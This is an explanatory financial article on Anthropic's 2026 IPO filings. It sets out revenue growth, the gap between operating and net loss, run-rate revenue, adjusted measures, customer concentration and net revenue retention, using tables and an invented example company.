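# Anthropic's revenue growth and losses in its October 2026 IPO prospectus

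## Anthropic's filings and the measures they use

Anthropic is a San Francisco company that develops the Claude family of AI models. On 26 October 2026 it published the prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. The prospectus included the first detailed accounts Anthropic had released. It reported revenue of $16,286 million for the six months to 30 June 2026, up from $1,163 million in the first half of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows $16.3 Billion First-Half Revenue, $80.7 Billion Loss* (2026). That is fourteen times as much. Its net loss for the same six months was $80,748 million, about five times its revenue, but its operating loss, the amount by which the costs of running the business exceeded sales, was only $693 million.

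These figures are consistent because each includes different items. The net loss is so large mainly because Anthropic had to record a non-cash charge on its convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares of the borrower) as its valuation rose.

Anthropic sells the use of its models. Developers and businesses send requests to Claude from their own software, directly or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and pay by the token, a small chunk of text that the model reads or writes. *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment-research firm Sacra, lists the cheaper Sonnet 5.5 model at $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, and Opus 5.5 at twice those prices. Individuals can instead subscribe for $20 a month, or $100 to $200 for higher limits, and large organisations pay for each seat plus usage. A program such as Claude Code, which reads a software project,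 edits its files and runs tests, may call the model many times for a single task, so a customer's bill can grow without any new users. Franzen (2026) reported in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* that usage-based revenue, which depends on how much customers use the models, made up 80% of the first-half total.

### The filings, June to November 2026

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first register them with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the markets regulator. The usual form for a first sale is the S-1, a registration statement whose main part, the prospectus, describes the company's business, risks, owners and finances for investors. SEC staff send comments on it, the company replies with amendments, and nobody may sell the shares until the registration statement becomes effective. The staff check whether the disclosure meets the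 rules but do not vouch for the numbers. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus", and it is a crime to tell a buyer otherwise.

On 1 June, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1. Confidential submission lets SEC staff review the document before investors and competitors see it. The company had not yet set a price or a number of shares. It said the submission gave it the option to go public after the review, if market conditions allowed.

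Nearly five months later, on 26 October, Anthropic (2026) announced the public S-1 and its plan to list on the Nasdaq exchange under the symbol ANT. The price range, the number of shares and the total of the company's commitments to buy compute, the computing capacity it uses to train models and run them for customers, were still blank, as Rijo (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO*, noted that third-quarter revenue was also blank. The financial statements stopped at 30 June, although the filing gave counts of large customers up to 30 September.

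Anthropic filled that gap a week later, on 2 November, with *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026; "the November amendment"). A first amendment usually answers comments from SEC staff or updates the accounts. This one updated the accounts, as Rijo (2026) explained in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Anthropic replaced its six-month statements with statements for the nine months to 30 September. It added third-quarter revenue of $16,956 million, and the net loss for the year to date rose to $104,039 million. The half-year figures did not change; first-half and third-quarter revenue add up exactly to the $33,242 million reported for the nine months.

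Anthropic gave a price range on 10 November, in a second amendment. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*, reported that the range was $70 to $78 a share for 825 million shares and that the roadshow, the company's round of meetings with investors, had started. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which followed a week later, divides the 825 million shares into 801,351,354 sold by the company and 23,648,646 sold by existing shareholders, who would keep the proceeds from theirs. The final IPO price was $83 a share, and the shares opened at $111.50 when trading began on 19 November, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*.

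### Which figures are audited

SEC rules require an audit of the annual accounts in an S-1, but not of accounts for part of a year. In an audit, an outside accounting firm tests a company's figures against its records and gives a formal opinion on them. The audit requirement covers Anthropic's annual results, including the 2025 net loss of $41.97 billion reported in IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026).

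Rijo reported that the accounts for the nine months to 30 September 2026 are unaudited. Those nine months include the first half of the year, so the $80.7 billion and $104 billion losses are both unaudited, as are the revenue figures for the same periods. The figures follow accounting rules, but no auditor has yet given an opinion on the full year.

Two other measures in the filings are not part of standard accounting. Anthropic devised adjusted operating income itself. Run-rate revenue is based on internal data that no outside party has verified, as Anthropic cautioned and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) repeated.

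### What each measure includes

Under the US accounting rules known as GAAP (generally accepted accounting principles), *revenue* is the value of what a company sold and delivered in a period that has ended, regardless of when customers pay. If a customer pays $240 in January for a year's subscription, the seller records $20 of revenue in each of the twelve months.

*Run-rate revenue* is recent sales scaled up to a year. Anthropic multiplies its usage fees over the latest 28 days by 13, which covers 364 days, then adds one month of subscription fees multiplied by 12. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026) takes this formula from the second amendment. It matches one that Willison (2026) quoted in May from a Reuters Breakingviews column by Karen Kwok.

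A run rate projects a few weeks of sales over a full year, so it can be well above reported revenue when sales are rising. Anthropic put its run rate at about $81 billion on 31 October, while Ehsan calculated that multiplying third-quarter revenue by four gives $67.8 billion. The run rate reflects October and the lower figure reflects the average of July to September, and sales were rising. Anthropic cautioned that holidays can make the run rate fluctuate, and that it can include fees from customers whom the company later finds to have broken its usage policies.

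*Operating income* is revenue minus the costs of running the business, which for Anthropic are mainly compute, staff, and sales and marketing. If these costs exceed revenue, the company has an operating loss. Operating income excludes interest, tax, and gains or losses on financing, which come later in the accounts.

Operating costs include stock-based pay, meaning the shares and share options that employees receive as compensation. *Adjusted operating income* excludes that pay and non-cash charitable contributions. On this measure Anthropic made $1,618 million in the first half of 2026. Adding the operating loss to that profit shows that the excluded items came to $2,311 million. The case for the adjustment is that neither item uses cash, so excluding them makes it easier to see whether customers' payments cover the cost of serving them and developing new models. However, employees accept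 shares in place of salary, and each new share reduces existing owners' stake in the company. Franzen was right to warn that the adjusted figure is not a profit under standard accounting rules.

Dina described the adjusted measure as also excluding the revaluation of the convertible notes. This is a mistake, because the revaluation was never part of operating income.

*Net income*, or net loss when it is negative, is what remains after every item of income and expense. It equals operating income plus interest earned, minus interest owed and tax, plus or minus any fair-value change, which is the non-cash gain or loss a company records when it revalues an instrument on its balance sheet. These items account for the $80,055 million difference between Anthropic's operating loss and its net loss for the first half, calculated by subtraction.

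*Operating cash flow* is the cash a company receives from customers in a period minus the cash it pays to suppliers, staff and others in the ordinary course of business. Unlike operating income, it excludes costs that need no cash, such as stock-based pay, and it depends on when cash changes hands, so a customer who pays early or a supplier who waits for payment raises it temporarily. It also excludes money from investors and money spent on equipment, which companies report elsewhere in the cash-flow statement.

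### One quarter at an invented company

Suppose a small firm called Tern sells translation software and bills its customers by use. In one quarter it delivers $1,000,000 of translations, which is its revenue. It spends $550,000 on computing and $350,000 on salaries, and it also gives its staff shares worth $150,000. Its operating costs are therefore $1,050,000, and its operating loss is $50,000.

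Tern's managers prefer to show investors a figure that excludes the $150,000 in share awards. Without them, the loss becomes an adjusted operating profit of $100,000.

Tern's operating cash flow is $250,000, which is higher than either version of its operating income. Tern collected $1,100,000, including $100,000 that one customer paid in advance for translations it will need next quarter. Tern paid its staff their $350,000 but only $500,000 of the computing bill, because the last $50,000 is not yet due. Part of the difference will reverse next quarter, when Tern must pay the $50,000 and do the work for which it already has the $100,000.

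Tern also has a convertible note. An investor lent it $500,000 and can take a fixed number of shares instead of repayment. Those shares were worth about $500,000 at the start of the quarter. Then a larger company offered to invest at a much higher valuation, and by the end of the quarter the same shares were worth $1,300,000. If Tern carries the note at fair value, its debt to the investor grows by $800,000, because the shares it may have to hand over are worth that much more. Tern records the increase as a loss. If interest and tax are zero, its net loss is $850,000.

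Tern's sales also rose towards the end of the quarter, reaching $400,000 in the last 28 days. That is an annual run rate of $5.2 million, although four quarters like this one would bring in only $4 million. For this quarter, Tern could truthfully announce a profit of $100,000, a loss of $50,000 or a loss of $850,000, and add that its business took in $250,000 more cash than it paid out.

### The first half of 2026 on each measure

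The table below shows Anthropic's results for January to June 2026. It omits run-rate revenue, which describes the pace of sales at a given date, not sales over a period. The percentages are calculated, and the cash-flow figure is precise only to the nearest $10 million.

| Measure | First half of 2026, $ million | As a share of revenue | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | 16,286 | 100% | EconoTimes |
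| Operating loss | −693 | −4% | EconoTimes |
| Adjusted operating income | 1,618 | 10% | EconoTimes |
| Net loss | −80,748 | −496% | EconoTimes |
| Operating cash flow | 3,930 | 24% | Franzen |

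## What was reported before the filing, from 2025 to September 2026

Anthropic published no accounts before October 2026, so outsiders relied on run-rate figures from its funding announcements and on forecasts and results that journalists obtained from people who had seen its investor documents. When the company submitted its draft S-1 in June, Garfinkle (2026) wrote in *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first*, "We have no real numbers yet." The filings later showed that most of these revenue figures were accurate. The profit figures are harder to judge because reports often didn't specify the measure of profit.

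### The run-rate figures

Anthropic's run rate was $4 billion in July 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street*. The company later reported about $9 billion at the end of 2025, $14 billion on 12 February 2026 and more than $30 billion on 6 April (Willison, 2026). On 28 May, when it announced a $65 billion funding round, Anthropic (2026) said the figure had passed $47 billion earlier that month. The table adds figures for other dates from Patience (2026), in *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, an analysis for the research firm Futurum, and from Cyprus Mail (2026), which cited a person familiar with the matter.

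| Date | Run-rate revenue | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2024 | $87 million | Patience |
| December 2024 | $1 billion | Patience |
| July 2025 | $4 billion | The Next Web |
| End of 2025 | about $9 billion | Willison |
| February 2026 | $14 billion | Willison |
| March 2026 | $19 billion | Patience |
| April 2026 | over $30 billion | Willison |
| May 2026 | over $47 billion | Anthropic |
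| End of July 2026 | over $65 billion | Cyprus Mail |

Anthropic's revenue grew faster than the company had forecast. The Next Web reported that Anthropic had told investors its run rate would exceed $50 billion by the end of July. *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (Rolfes, 2026), a note for the data firm PitchBook, gave the end of June as the date for the same $50 billion. By the end of July, the run rate was at least 30% above $50 billion.

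Readers can check these numbers against the accounts. If sales rise fairly steadily, a run rate from the middle of a quarter should be close to four times that quarter's revenue. Anthropic's revenue for April to June 2026 was $11,555 million, and four times that is $46.2 billion. Its run rate for May, the middle month, was $47 billion.

Where's Your Ed At's *Anthropic's "Profitability" Swindle* argued in May that Anthropic's run rates were inconsistent with a statement about lifetime revenue by Krishna Rao, its chief financial officer. If Rao and the leaks were both right, it said, Anthropic had made over 90% of its lifetime revenue in the first quarter of 2026, and its earlier run rates were imaginary. The accounts rule out a share that high. Sacra gives revenue of $4,585 million for 2025 and $4,731 million for the first quarter of 2026, so that quarter accounted for at most 51% of lifetime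 revenue up to then. Either the newsletter misread Rao's statement or the statement understated sales.

The newsletter also converted the run rates into monthly sales, which totaled $5.25 billion for the first quarter, 11% more than Anthropic later reported. Much of the excess probably comes from March. The run rate announced on 6 April reflects the final weeks of March, when sales were higher than at the start of the month, so applying it to the whole month overstates March sales.

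Willison and Evans (2026) both defended the figures, arguing that inventing them would be securities fraud and that the S-1 would soon expose it. They were right about the size of the business, but a run rate cannot show how long sales will stay at that level.

### Why a $9 billion run rate fits $4.6 billion of revenue

At the end of 2025, Anthropic's run rate was about twice its revenue for the year, because the run rate reflects only the last weeks of December while the year's revenue goes back to January. In January the company was selling at a rate of about $1 billion a year, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI.

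If the run rate rose in a straight line from $1 billion at the start of January to $4 billion at mid-year, and then in another straight line to $9 billion at the end of December, it averaged $2.5 billion a year in the first half and $6.5 billion in the second. Six months at each average would bring in $1.25 billion and $3.25 billion, for a rough total of $4.5 billion. That is within 2% of the revenue that Anthropic reported.

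Its quarterly sales rose in the same way. The second-quarter figure below comes from documents reported in Bloomberg's *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter* (Lipschultz and Metz, 2026). The other figures are calculated by subtraction from Anthropic's six-, nine- and twelve-month totals.

| Quarter of 2025 | Revenue, $ million | Multiplied by four, $ billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
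| January to March | 376 | 1.5 |
| April to June | 787 | 3.1 |
| July to September | 1,382 | 5.5 |
| October to December | 2,040 | 8.2 |

Sales in the last quarter ran at an annual rate of $8.2 billion and were still rising, so one would expect a run rate of about $9 billion by the end of December.

News reports sometimes confused run rate with revenue. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Annual Revenue Reportedly Reaches $4 Billion*, published in July 2025, described the $4 billion run rate as "yearly revenue". Anthropic's actual revenue for the first six months of 2025 was less than a third of $4 billion.

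A $10 billion figure reported in May 2026 is just as easy to misread. CNBC's *Anthropic set to hit $10.9 billion in revenue during second quarter* compared the forecast with sales "for all of last year" and then said that revenue in 2026 had reached $10 billion. Quartz (2026) repeated the number as a total for 2026 so far. That total is plausible, since the first quarter had brought in $4.7 billion and seven weeks of a much larger second quarter had passed. The figure cannot be revenue for 2025, which was less than half as much.

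A good estimate of Anthropic's 2025 sales had been available since January 2026. Muppidi's *Anthropic Hikes 2026 Revenue Forecast 20%*, in The Information, reported that the company expected its sales to quadruple in 2026 to as much as $18 billion, which implies sales of about $4.5 billion in 2025.

### Leaked forecasts and results

In that January forecast, Anthropic expected at most $18 billion in revenue for all of 2026. Its revenue for the first nine months alone was 85% higher. Reuters could not verify the forecast at the time (Dey, 2026, *Anthropic hikes 2026 revenue forecast 20%, The Information reports*).

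In May, while Anthropic was raising money, The Wall Street Journal reported that the company expected second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion, up from $4.8 billion in the first quarter. It also forecast an operating profit of $559 million, which would be its first in any quarter. Anthropic had earlier told investors not to expect a full year of profit before 2028, according to The Daily Upside.

Second-quarter revenue was $11,555 million, 6% above the forecast. Several reports had pointed out that it would exceed revenue for all of 2025, but first-quarter revenue had already done so, by $146 million.

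Rolfes explained that the $559 million profit forecast included the cost of training models but excluded stock-based pay, which makes it closer to Anthropic's adjusted operating income than to operating income under accounting rules. Sacra gives an adjusted operating margin of 19% for the quarter, which works out to adjusted operating income of about $2.2 billion, nearly four times the forecast. Operating income under accounting rules was $974 million, so Anthropic beat the forecast even after counting the stock-based pay that the forecast left out.

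Lower compute spending per dollar of revenue accounts for more than half of the difference on the adjusted measure. Rolfes wrote that the May forecast implied Anthropic would spend 56 cents on compute for each dollar of revenue. Sacra's figures work out to 48 cents. On revenue of $11,555 million, that eight-cent gap comes to about $0.9 billion of the total difference of about $1.6 billion. The rest came from higher sales and from other costs that grew more slowly than revenue.

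According to Patience, Anthropic had also warned investors that spending on data centres could push later quarters back into loss. The company had an operating loss of $567 million in the next quarter.

By August the leaks included results as well as forecasts. Lipschultz and Metz reported first-quarter revenue of $4.73 billion and, for the second quarter, preliminary revenue of more than $11.5 billion and positive adjusted operating income. They cautioned that Anthropic might still revise the figures, but Anthropic confirmed all three in the S-1.

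Later that month, a Bloomberg story in The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Anthropic expects to match SpaceX’s record IPO size or top it*, gave the first figures for annual losses. The net loss was almost $42 billion in 2025, up from about $8.3 billion in 2024. The 2025 figure matches the $41.97 billion in the S-1. Anthropic had not spent about $10 for every dollar of sales, though a reader who saw only the loss figure could have concluded that it had.

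Reuters reporters reviewed the draft prospectus at the end of September and found an explanation for the 2025 loss. About $34 billion of it was an accounting charge from revaluing convertible financing, as in the 2026 accounts, according to Dina (2026), who summarised their findings in *'We must pay Google the difference'*. The operating loss was $8.06 billion, up from $2.98 billion in 2024. Operating expenses were $12.65 billion, including $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure, three times as much as a year earlier.

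The 2024 net loss also exceeded the operating loss by about $5.3 billion. In both years, most of the net loss came from outside the company's operations. The Reuters report therefore gave readers reason to expect a large gap between the two losses in the 2026 accounts.

### SemiAnalysis's forecast of a $1 billion profit

On 8 July, Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026) forecast in *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* that Anthropic would make a profit of more than $1 billion in the third quarter. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, and estimate an AI lab's finances from the bottom up, by product, price tier and type of customer.

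Their headline did not specify the measure of profit, but a podcast by the SemiAnalysis team later in July helps to establish it. According to the summary in *SemiAnalysis Tokenomics* (Fireside Alpha, 2026), Anthropic's operating profit before stock-based pay had turned positive in the second quarter and could pass $1 billion in the third. The forecast most likely referred to this measure, not to net income.

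The economist Brad DeLong tried to reconstruct the reasoning. In DeLong (2026), in *(SEMI-)CROSSPOST*, the profit comes from an operating margin of about 10% on quarterly revenue of $11 billion to $12 billion. Three developments would support that margin:

- New chips and better software let Anthropic produce far more tokens for the same money.
- Customers were moving to more expensive models.
- Cloud partners owned much of the hardware, so Anthropic could sell through them without committing to as much fixed spending of its own.

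DeLong found the result surprising but attainable. The doubts were that afterwards competitors might slow Anthropic's growth, chip and cloud suppliers might raise their prices, and customers might cut their AI budgets once the first enthusiasm passed.

Third-quarter revenue was at least 40% more than DeLong had assumed. Sacra put the adjusted operating margin at 15%, which gives an adjusted operating profit of about $2.5 billion, so the forecast proved correct by a wide margin on Anthropic's own adjusted measure.

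SemiAnalysis's forecast did not hold on a measure that excludes only stock-based pay. Anthropic's adjusted figure also excludes non-cash charitable contributions, which in the third quarter included about $2 billion for matching donations. Counting that cost reduces operating profit before stock-based pay to about $0.5 billion, half of what SemiAnalysis had forecast. SemiAnalysis probably did not model such a charge in July, so the adjusted figure is the fairer test of how well it understood the business. Still, a reader who took the headline to mean profit under standard accounting rules would have been badly misled, because Anthropic had an operating loss on that basis.

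Anthropic's own guidance was more specific and proved correct. In September it told shareholders to expect a second consecutive quarter of positive adjusted operating income, according to *Anthropic expects a second adjusted profit as its IPO nears* (Dina, 2026), which cited the Financial Times and CNBC.

### What analysts wanted the S-1 to answer

Analysts raised questions in June, soon after the confidential submission. Rolfes named five things investors still needed to know before they could judge the $965 billion valuation from May: gross margin, the make-up of revenue, profit under accounting rules, control of the company and total compute cost. Patience considered the most important issue to be the accounting for sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, where Anthropic records the full price the customer pays and OpenAI records only its own share.

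Both expected this accounting to make a visible difference. Patience predicted that the gap between the run rate and the revenue in the accounts would be "the single most-discussed line in the S-1", and Rolfes thought the S-1 would probably redefine the revenue figure. Neither prediction came true. The quarterly revenue in the S-1 matched the leaked figures and was in line with the May run rate, so Anthropic had not switched to a narrower definition, and its revenue still isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's.

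Rolfes had estimated stock-based pay at $500 million to $1.5 billion a quarter and warned that it could turn the expected second-quarter profit into a loss. The S-1 showed that operating income for that quarter was still positive. The adjustments came to about $1.2 billion, calculated from Sacra's margin.

Anthropic disclosed how its revenue was split between usage and subscriptions. It also disclosed net revenue retention, which compares a group of customers' current spending with the same group's spending a year earlier. Rolfes had estimated 140%, with 170% as the upper limit. The reported figure was about 900%, according to Sacra, so customers who had spent $100 a year earlier were now spending about $900. Rolfes had treated Anthropic like a fast-growing software company, whose customers add users and features gradually, but Anthropic's customers had multiplied their use of the models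 within a year.

Anthropic answered the question about the total cost of compute only in the November amendment, with purchase and lease commitments of about $895.4 billion.

Gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, is still uncertain. Rolfes called it the figure the valuation depended on most, and estimated about 44% for the second quarter by counting all compute as a direct cost. The Financial Times later put it above 80%, but Dina noted that this excluded the cost of training models and payments to partners such as Amazon. Readers cannot use the accounts to choose between these figures, because the compute and infrastructure expense covers more than serving customers. Sacra cautions against deriving a gross margin from that expense.

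## Revenue growth to June 2026 and the customers behind it

Anthropic began selling its models in 2023 and had revenue of $41 million that year. Revenue rose to $386 million in 2024 and $4,585 million in 2025 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). In the second quarter of 2026 it was $11,555 million, two and a half times the total for 2025.

Most of this growth probably came from customers who were already using Claude a year earlier and now spend several times as much. Many of them have no long-term contract, so they could cut their spending as quickly as they raised it.

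### Revenue by quarter

All increases and growth rates in the table are calculations. The three approximate entries rely on an estimate of revenue for the fourth quarter of 2024. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, First Read* (2026) noted that, according to the S-1, revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 86 times revenue in the fourth quarter of 2024. Anthropic later reported third-quarter revenue of $16,956 million, and dividing that by 86 gives the estimate of about $197 million.

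| Quarter | Revenue, $ million | Increase on previous quarter, $ million | Growth on previous quarter | Growth on a year earlier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January to March 2025 | 376 | about 180 | about 91% | – |
| April to June 2025 | 787 | 411 | 109% | – |
| July to September 2025 | 1,382 | 595 | 76% | – |
| October to December 2025 | 2,040 | 658 | 48% | about 930% |
| January to March 2026 | 4,731 | 2,691 | 132% | 1,158% |
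| April to June 2026 | 11,555 | 6,824 | 144% | 1,368% |

Year-on-year growth of 1,368% is equivalent to steady growth of 96% a quarter, but the actual pace was uneven. Quarterly growth slowed to 48% by the end of 2025 and then sped up sharply. Had it stayed at 48% for two more quarters, revenue would have been about $4.4 billion in the second quarter of 2026, well under half of what Anthropic reported.

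Year-on-year growth is also slow to show a change. If Anthropic's sales had stayed at $11,555 million a quarter after June 2026, third-quarter sales would still have been 736% higher than a year earlier, and fourth-quarter sales 466% higher. An investor who looked only at the annual comparison could have missed for months that growth had stopped.

Quarter-on-quarter growth shows such a change immediately, but a percentage doesn't show how much revenue was added. Revenue roughly doubled in the second quarter of 2025, an increase of $411 million. The 144% growth a year later added 17 times as much. Extrapolating that rate would be unrealistic, because four more quarters of 144% growth would bring quarterly revenue to $411 billion.

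Many press reports on the filing cited revenue growth of 1,300%. This is the increase for the first half, and it means revenue was 14 times as high, not 13. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, put the multiple at roughly 13.5, apparently by using rounded numbers. The "nearly 15-fold" figure that Rijo quoted from an Adweek headline is for the second quarter only.

### Why customers spent more

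About $13.1 billion of the first half's revenue was usage-based, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). That leaves about $3.2 billion for subscriptions. The proportions were nearly the same over the first nine months of the year, for which Sacra put usage-based revenue at $26.3 billion and subscriptions at $6.9 billion.

Kahn described the usage-based part as money from enterprise customers, as opposed to individual subscriptions, but companies also buy monthly seats for their staff, and independent developers can pay by the token. The business share of revenue is still probably similar to the usage-based share, since Patience separately estimated in June that enterprise clients supplied about 80% of revenue.

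The split by billing method doesn't isolate Claude Code either, because users can pay for it through a subscription or by usage. Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026) reports that Claude Code's run rate had passed $2.5 billion by February 2026, when Anthropic announced a funding round, and had more than doubled in about six weeks. The $2.5 billion was about 18% of Anthropic's total run rate of $14 billion. The number of weekly users had also doubled, so Claude Code seems to have grown in those weeks mainly by adding users.

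Anthropic's total run rate had risen by about $5 billion since the end of 2025, and Claude Code accounted for at least $1.25 billion, or a quarter, of that increase. Other companies also build coding tools on Anthropic's models and pay for the tokens those tools use, so coding as a whole contributed more, though it is unclear how much more.

Coding agents are lucrative for a company that charges by the token because they use so many. Suppose a user sends Sonnet 5.5 a 1,000-token question and gets 500 tokens back. At $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, the exchange costs 0.7 cents. If a developer instead asks an agent to fix a bug, the agent might call the model 40 times, and each time the model might read 50,000 tokens of code and earlier results and write 1,000. That adds up to 2 million tokens read and 40,000 written, which cost $4.40, more than 600 times as much as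 the question. Anthropic discounts text the model has already read, so the real bill would be lower, but still far higher than for a chat.

Rolfes, the PitchBook analyst who wrote about the S-1 in June, said in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* that customers were deploying more agents, the agents were completing more steps, and each task was using more tokens.

Anthropic gave a similar explanation in February, saying that businesses start with one use, such as Claude Code or direct access to the models for their own software, and then add others. The number of customers spending more than $100,000 a year, measured by run rate, had grown sevenfold in twelve months.

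### Customers by size

Anthropic later counted its large customers by actual revenue over the twelve months to 30 September 2026. More than 11,900 had generated at least $100,000. Rijo noted that the count includes organisations and what Anthropic calls prosumers, individuals who use a product at a professional level. The table's numbers for the two middle groups are calculated by subtraction from Anthropic's rounded totals.

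| Revenue from the customer over twelve months | Number of customers |
| --- | --- |
| $10 million or more | about 250 |
| $1 million to $10 million | about 1,650 |
| $100,000 to $1 million | about 10,000 |
| Less than $100,000 | about 40 million |

According to Sacra, the 11,900 large customers brought in $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue for the twelve months. The 40 million smaller customers brought in the rest, an average of about $230 each, which is close to the price of a year of a $20-a-month subscription.

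The average large customer generated about $2.2 million in revenue, but a few very big accounts raise that average. Anthropic's five largest customers generated about $8.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026 alone. Without them, the average is at most about $1.5 million.

Earlier counts were based on annualised spending, which is a looser test. Patience reported that customers spending above $1 million on that basis had doubled from 500 in February to more than 1,000 by early April. A company that began spending $100,000 a month in August would pass that test by September, since its annual rate would be $1.2 million, but it would have spent only $200,000 on the twelve-month test. The rise from 1,000 to more than 1,900 therefore understates how many customers reached an annual rate above $1 million between April and September.

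### What 900% retention means

Anthropic put its net revenue retention at about 900% at 30 September. The measure excludes customers who joined during the year and counts those who left as spending zero, so it doesn't show how many stayed.

Imagine a seller of AI models that had three customers a year ago:

| Customer | Spending a year ago | Spending now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software company | $60,000 | $780,000 |
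| Bank | $30,000 | $120,000 |
| Design studio | $10,000 | $0 |
| Total | $100,000 | $900,000 |

The seller's net revenue retention is 900%, even though it lost one of its three customers and the bank only quadrupled its spending. The software company accounts for almost all of the increase. If a law firm also became a customer during the year and now spends $300,000, total revenue is $1.2 million, but retention is still 900%.

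The same arithmetic gives a rough split of Anthropic's revenue between existing and new customers. Revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1,382 million. If the customers from that quarter now spend nine times as much, they account for about $12.4 billion of the $16,956 million in the third quarter of 2026, or 73%. Comparing the last twelve months with the twelve months before gives 70%. Both results assume that Anthropic's measure covers all its customers. If it does, new customers brought in less than a third of revenue.

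Growth like this cannot continue for long, because a company can move from a small trial to using Claude in every team only once. Suppose a company with 500 programmers spent $100,000 on Claude in its first year, or $200 per programmer. At 900% retention, it would spend $900,000 in the second year, $8.1 million in the third and $72.9 million in the fourth. That is about $146,000 per programmer, roughly what many American programmers earn.

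Another year of 900% retention across Anthropic as a whole would raise its revenue from $35.3 billion over the past twelve months to about $318 billion, and a second would raise it to $2.9 trillion. But Anthropic warned in its S-1, as quoted by Kahn, "We expect our revenue growth rate to decline over time". Retention could fall a long way without revenue shrinking, since at 200% existing customers would still double their spending each year.

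Before the filing, PitchBook (2026) suggested a stricter test of retention. It said it would lower its score for the quality of Anthropic's revenue if retention without Google and Amazon fell below 120%. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that both companies, like Microsoft, sell computing capacity to Anthropic, own shares in it and buy its models for their own use or products. A supplier that is also a shareholder may have reasons to buy that an ordinary customer doesn't, so the test is sensible, but the overall retention figure of 900% doesn't show whether Anthropic passes it.

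### Large customers and short commitments

In 2025 two customers each supplied 12% of Anthropic's revenue, or about $550 million, according to Reuters' review of the draft prospectus, as summarised by 龙 (Long Yue) in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*. The draft didn't name them. QbitAI (2026), a Chinese technology outlet, recalled a report by The Information that Anthropic's two largest customers contributed about $1.2 billion of its run rate when that was about $4 billion. Some investors guessed that these customers were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, coding tools that let users choose between models from several companies. The guess is plausible but unconfirmed.

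Anthropic now depends less on any single customer. None supplied more than 10% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra, and the top five together supplied about 25%. The top five's share was 21% in the third quarter, which implies about 29% for the first half. Even so, they generated an average of about $1.7 billion each over the nine months, so losing one of average size would remove about 5% of revenue.

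Kahn reported that many contracts let large customers reduce their usage or end the agreement with little or no notice. At the end of June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue for services it had yet to deliver. That was less than its second-quarter sales, and customers may take years to use some of those services. By 30 September the amount had risen to $13.8 billion, but sales had grown faster, so it equaled a smaller share of a quarter's sales.

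Anthropic may lose some business from companies that build on Claude as it expands its own range of products. Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which makes software for reviewing contracts, shifted much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing product, Claude for Legal. Cursor, which competes with Claude Code, built one of its coding models on an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

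Rolfes called Anthropic's revenue "repeatable but not necessarily contractual", which seems right. Existing customers have so far chosen to buy much more. Usage-based billing made that easy, since a company could do ten times as much work with Claude without negotiating for ten times as many seats. But the same contracts give Anthropic little protection if a competitor releases a better or cheaper model.

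Anthropic has responded by offering lower token prices to companies that sign non-cancellable, multi-year agreements with a minimum spend, according to Kahn. These agreements make future revenue more certain but reduce revenue per token.

### Revenue from customers who broke the rules

Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found had violated its usage policies or commercial terms. On revenue of $33.242 billion, that is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, at least four times the company's total revenue in 2024.

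Anthropic will not necessarily lose all the revenue from the customers it flagged. The 5% to 7% estimate covers past revenue from those customers and isn't a forecast of how much stricter enforcement would cost, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). Some of them may also have used Claude for permitted work. But the estimate excludes violators Anthropic hasn't found.

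The company said that tighter enforcement could slow its growth but that it didn't know when or by how much. Losing the whole amount would be a one-time reduction of at most 7%, which is small for a company whose revenue more than doubled in one quarter but would matter more once growth slows.

### Sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft

A company that already rents servers from Amazon can add Claude to its Amazon bill without a separate contract or approval from its purchasing department. Amazon collects the money, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. Google and Microsoft run similar marketplaces. Nolan reported that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through these three companies, which also compete with Anthropic for users.

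The share of sales that came through Amazon and Google was much lower two years earlier. Long Yue gives the percentages. The dollar amounts for those sales in 2023 and 2024, and for other sales in every year, are calculated.

| Year | Through Amazon and Google | Sales through them, $ million | Other sales, $ million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 11% | 5 | 36 |
| 2024 | 32% | 124 | 262 |
| 2025 | 47% | 2,160 | 2,425 |

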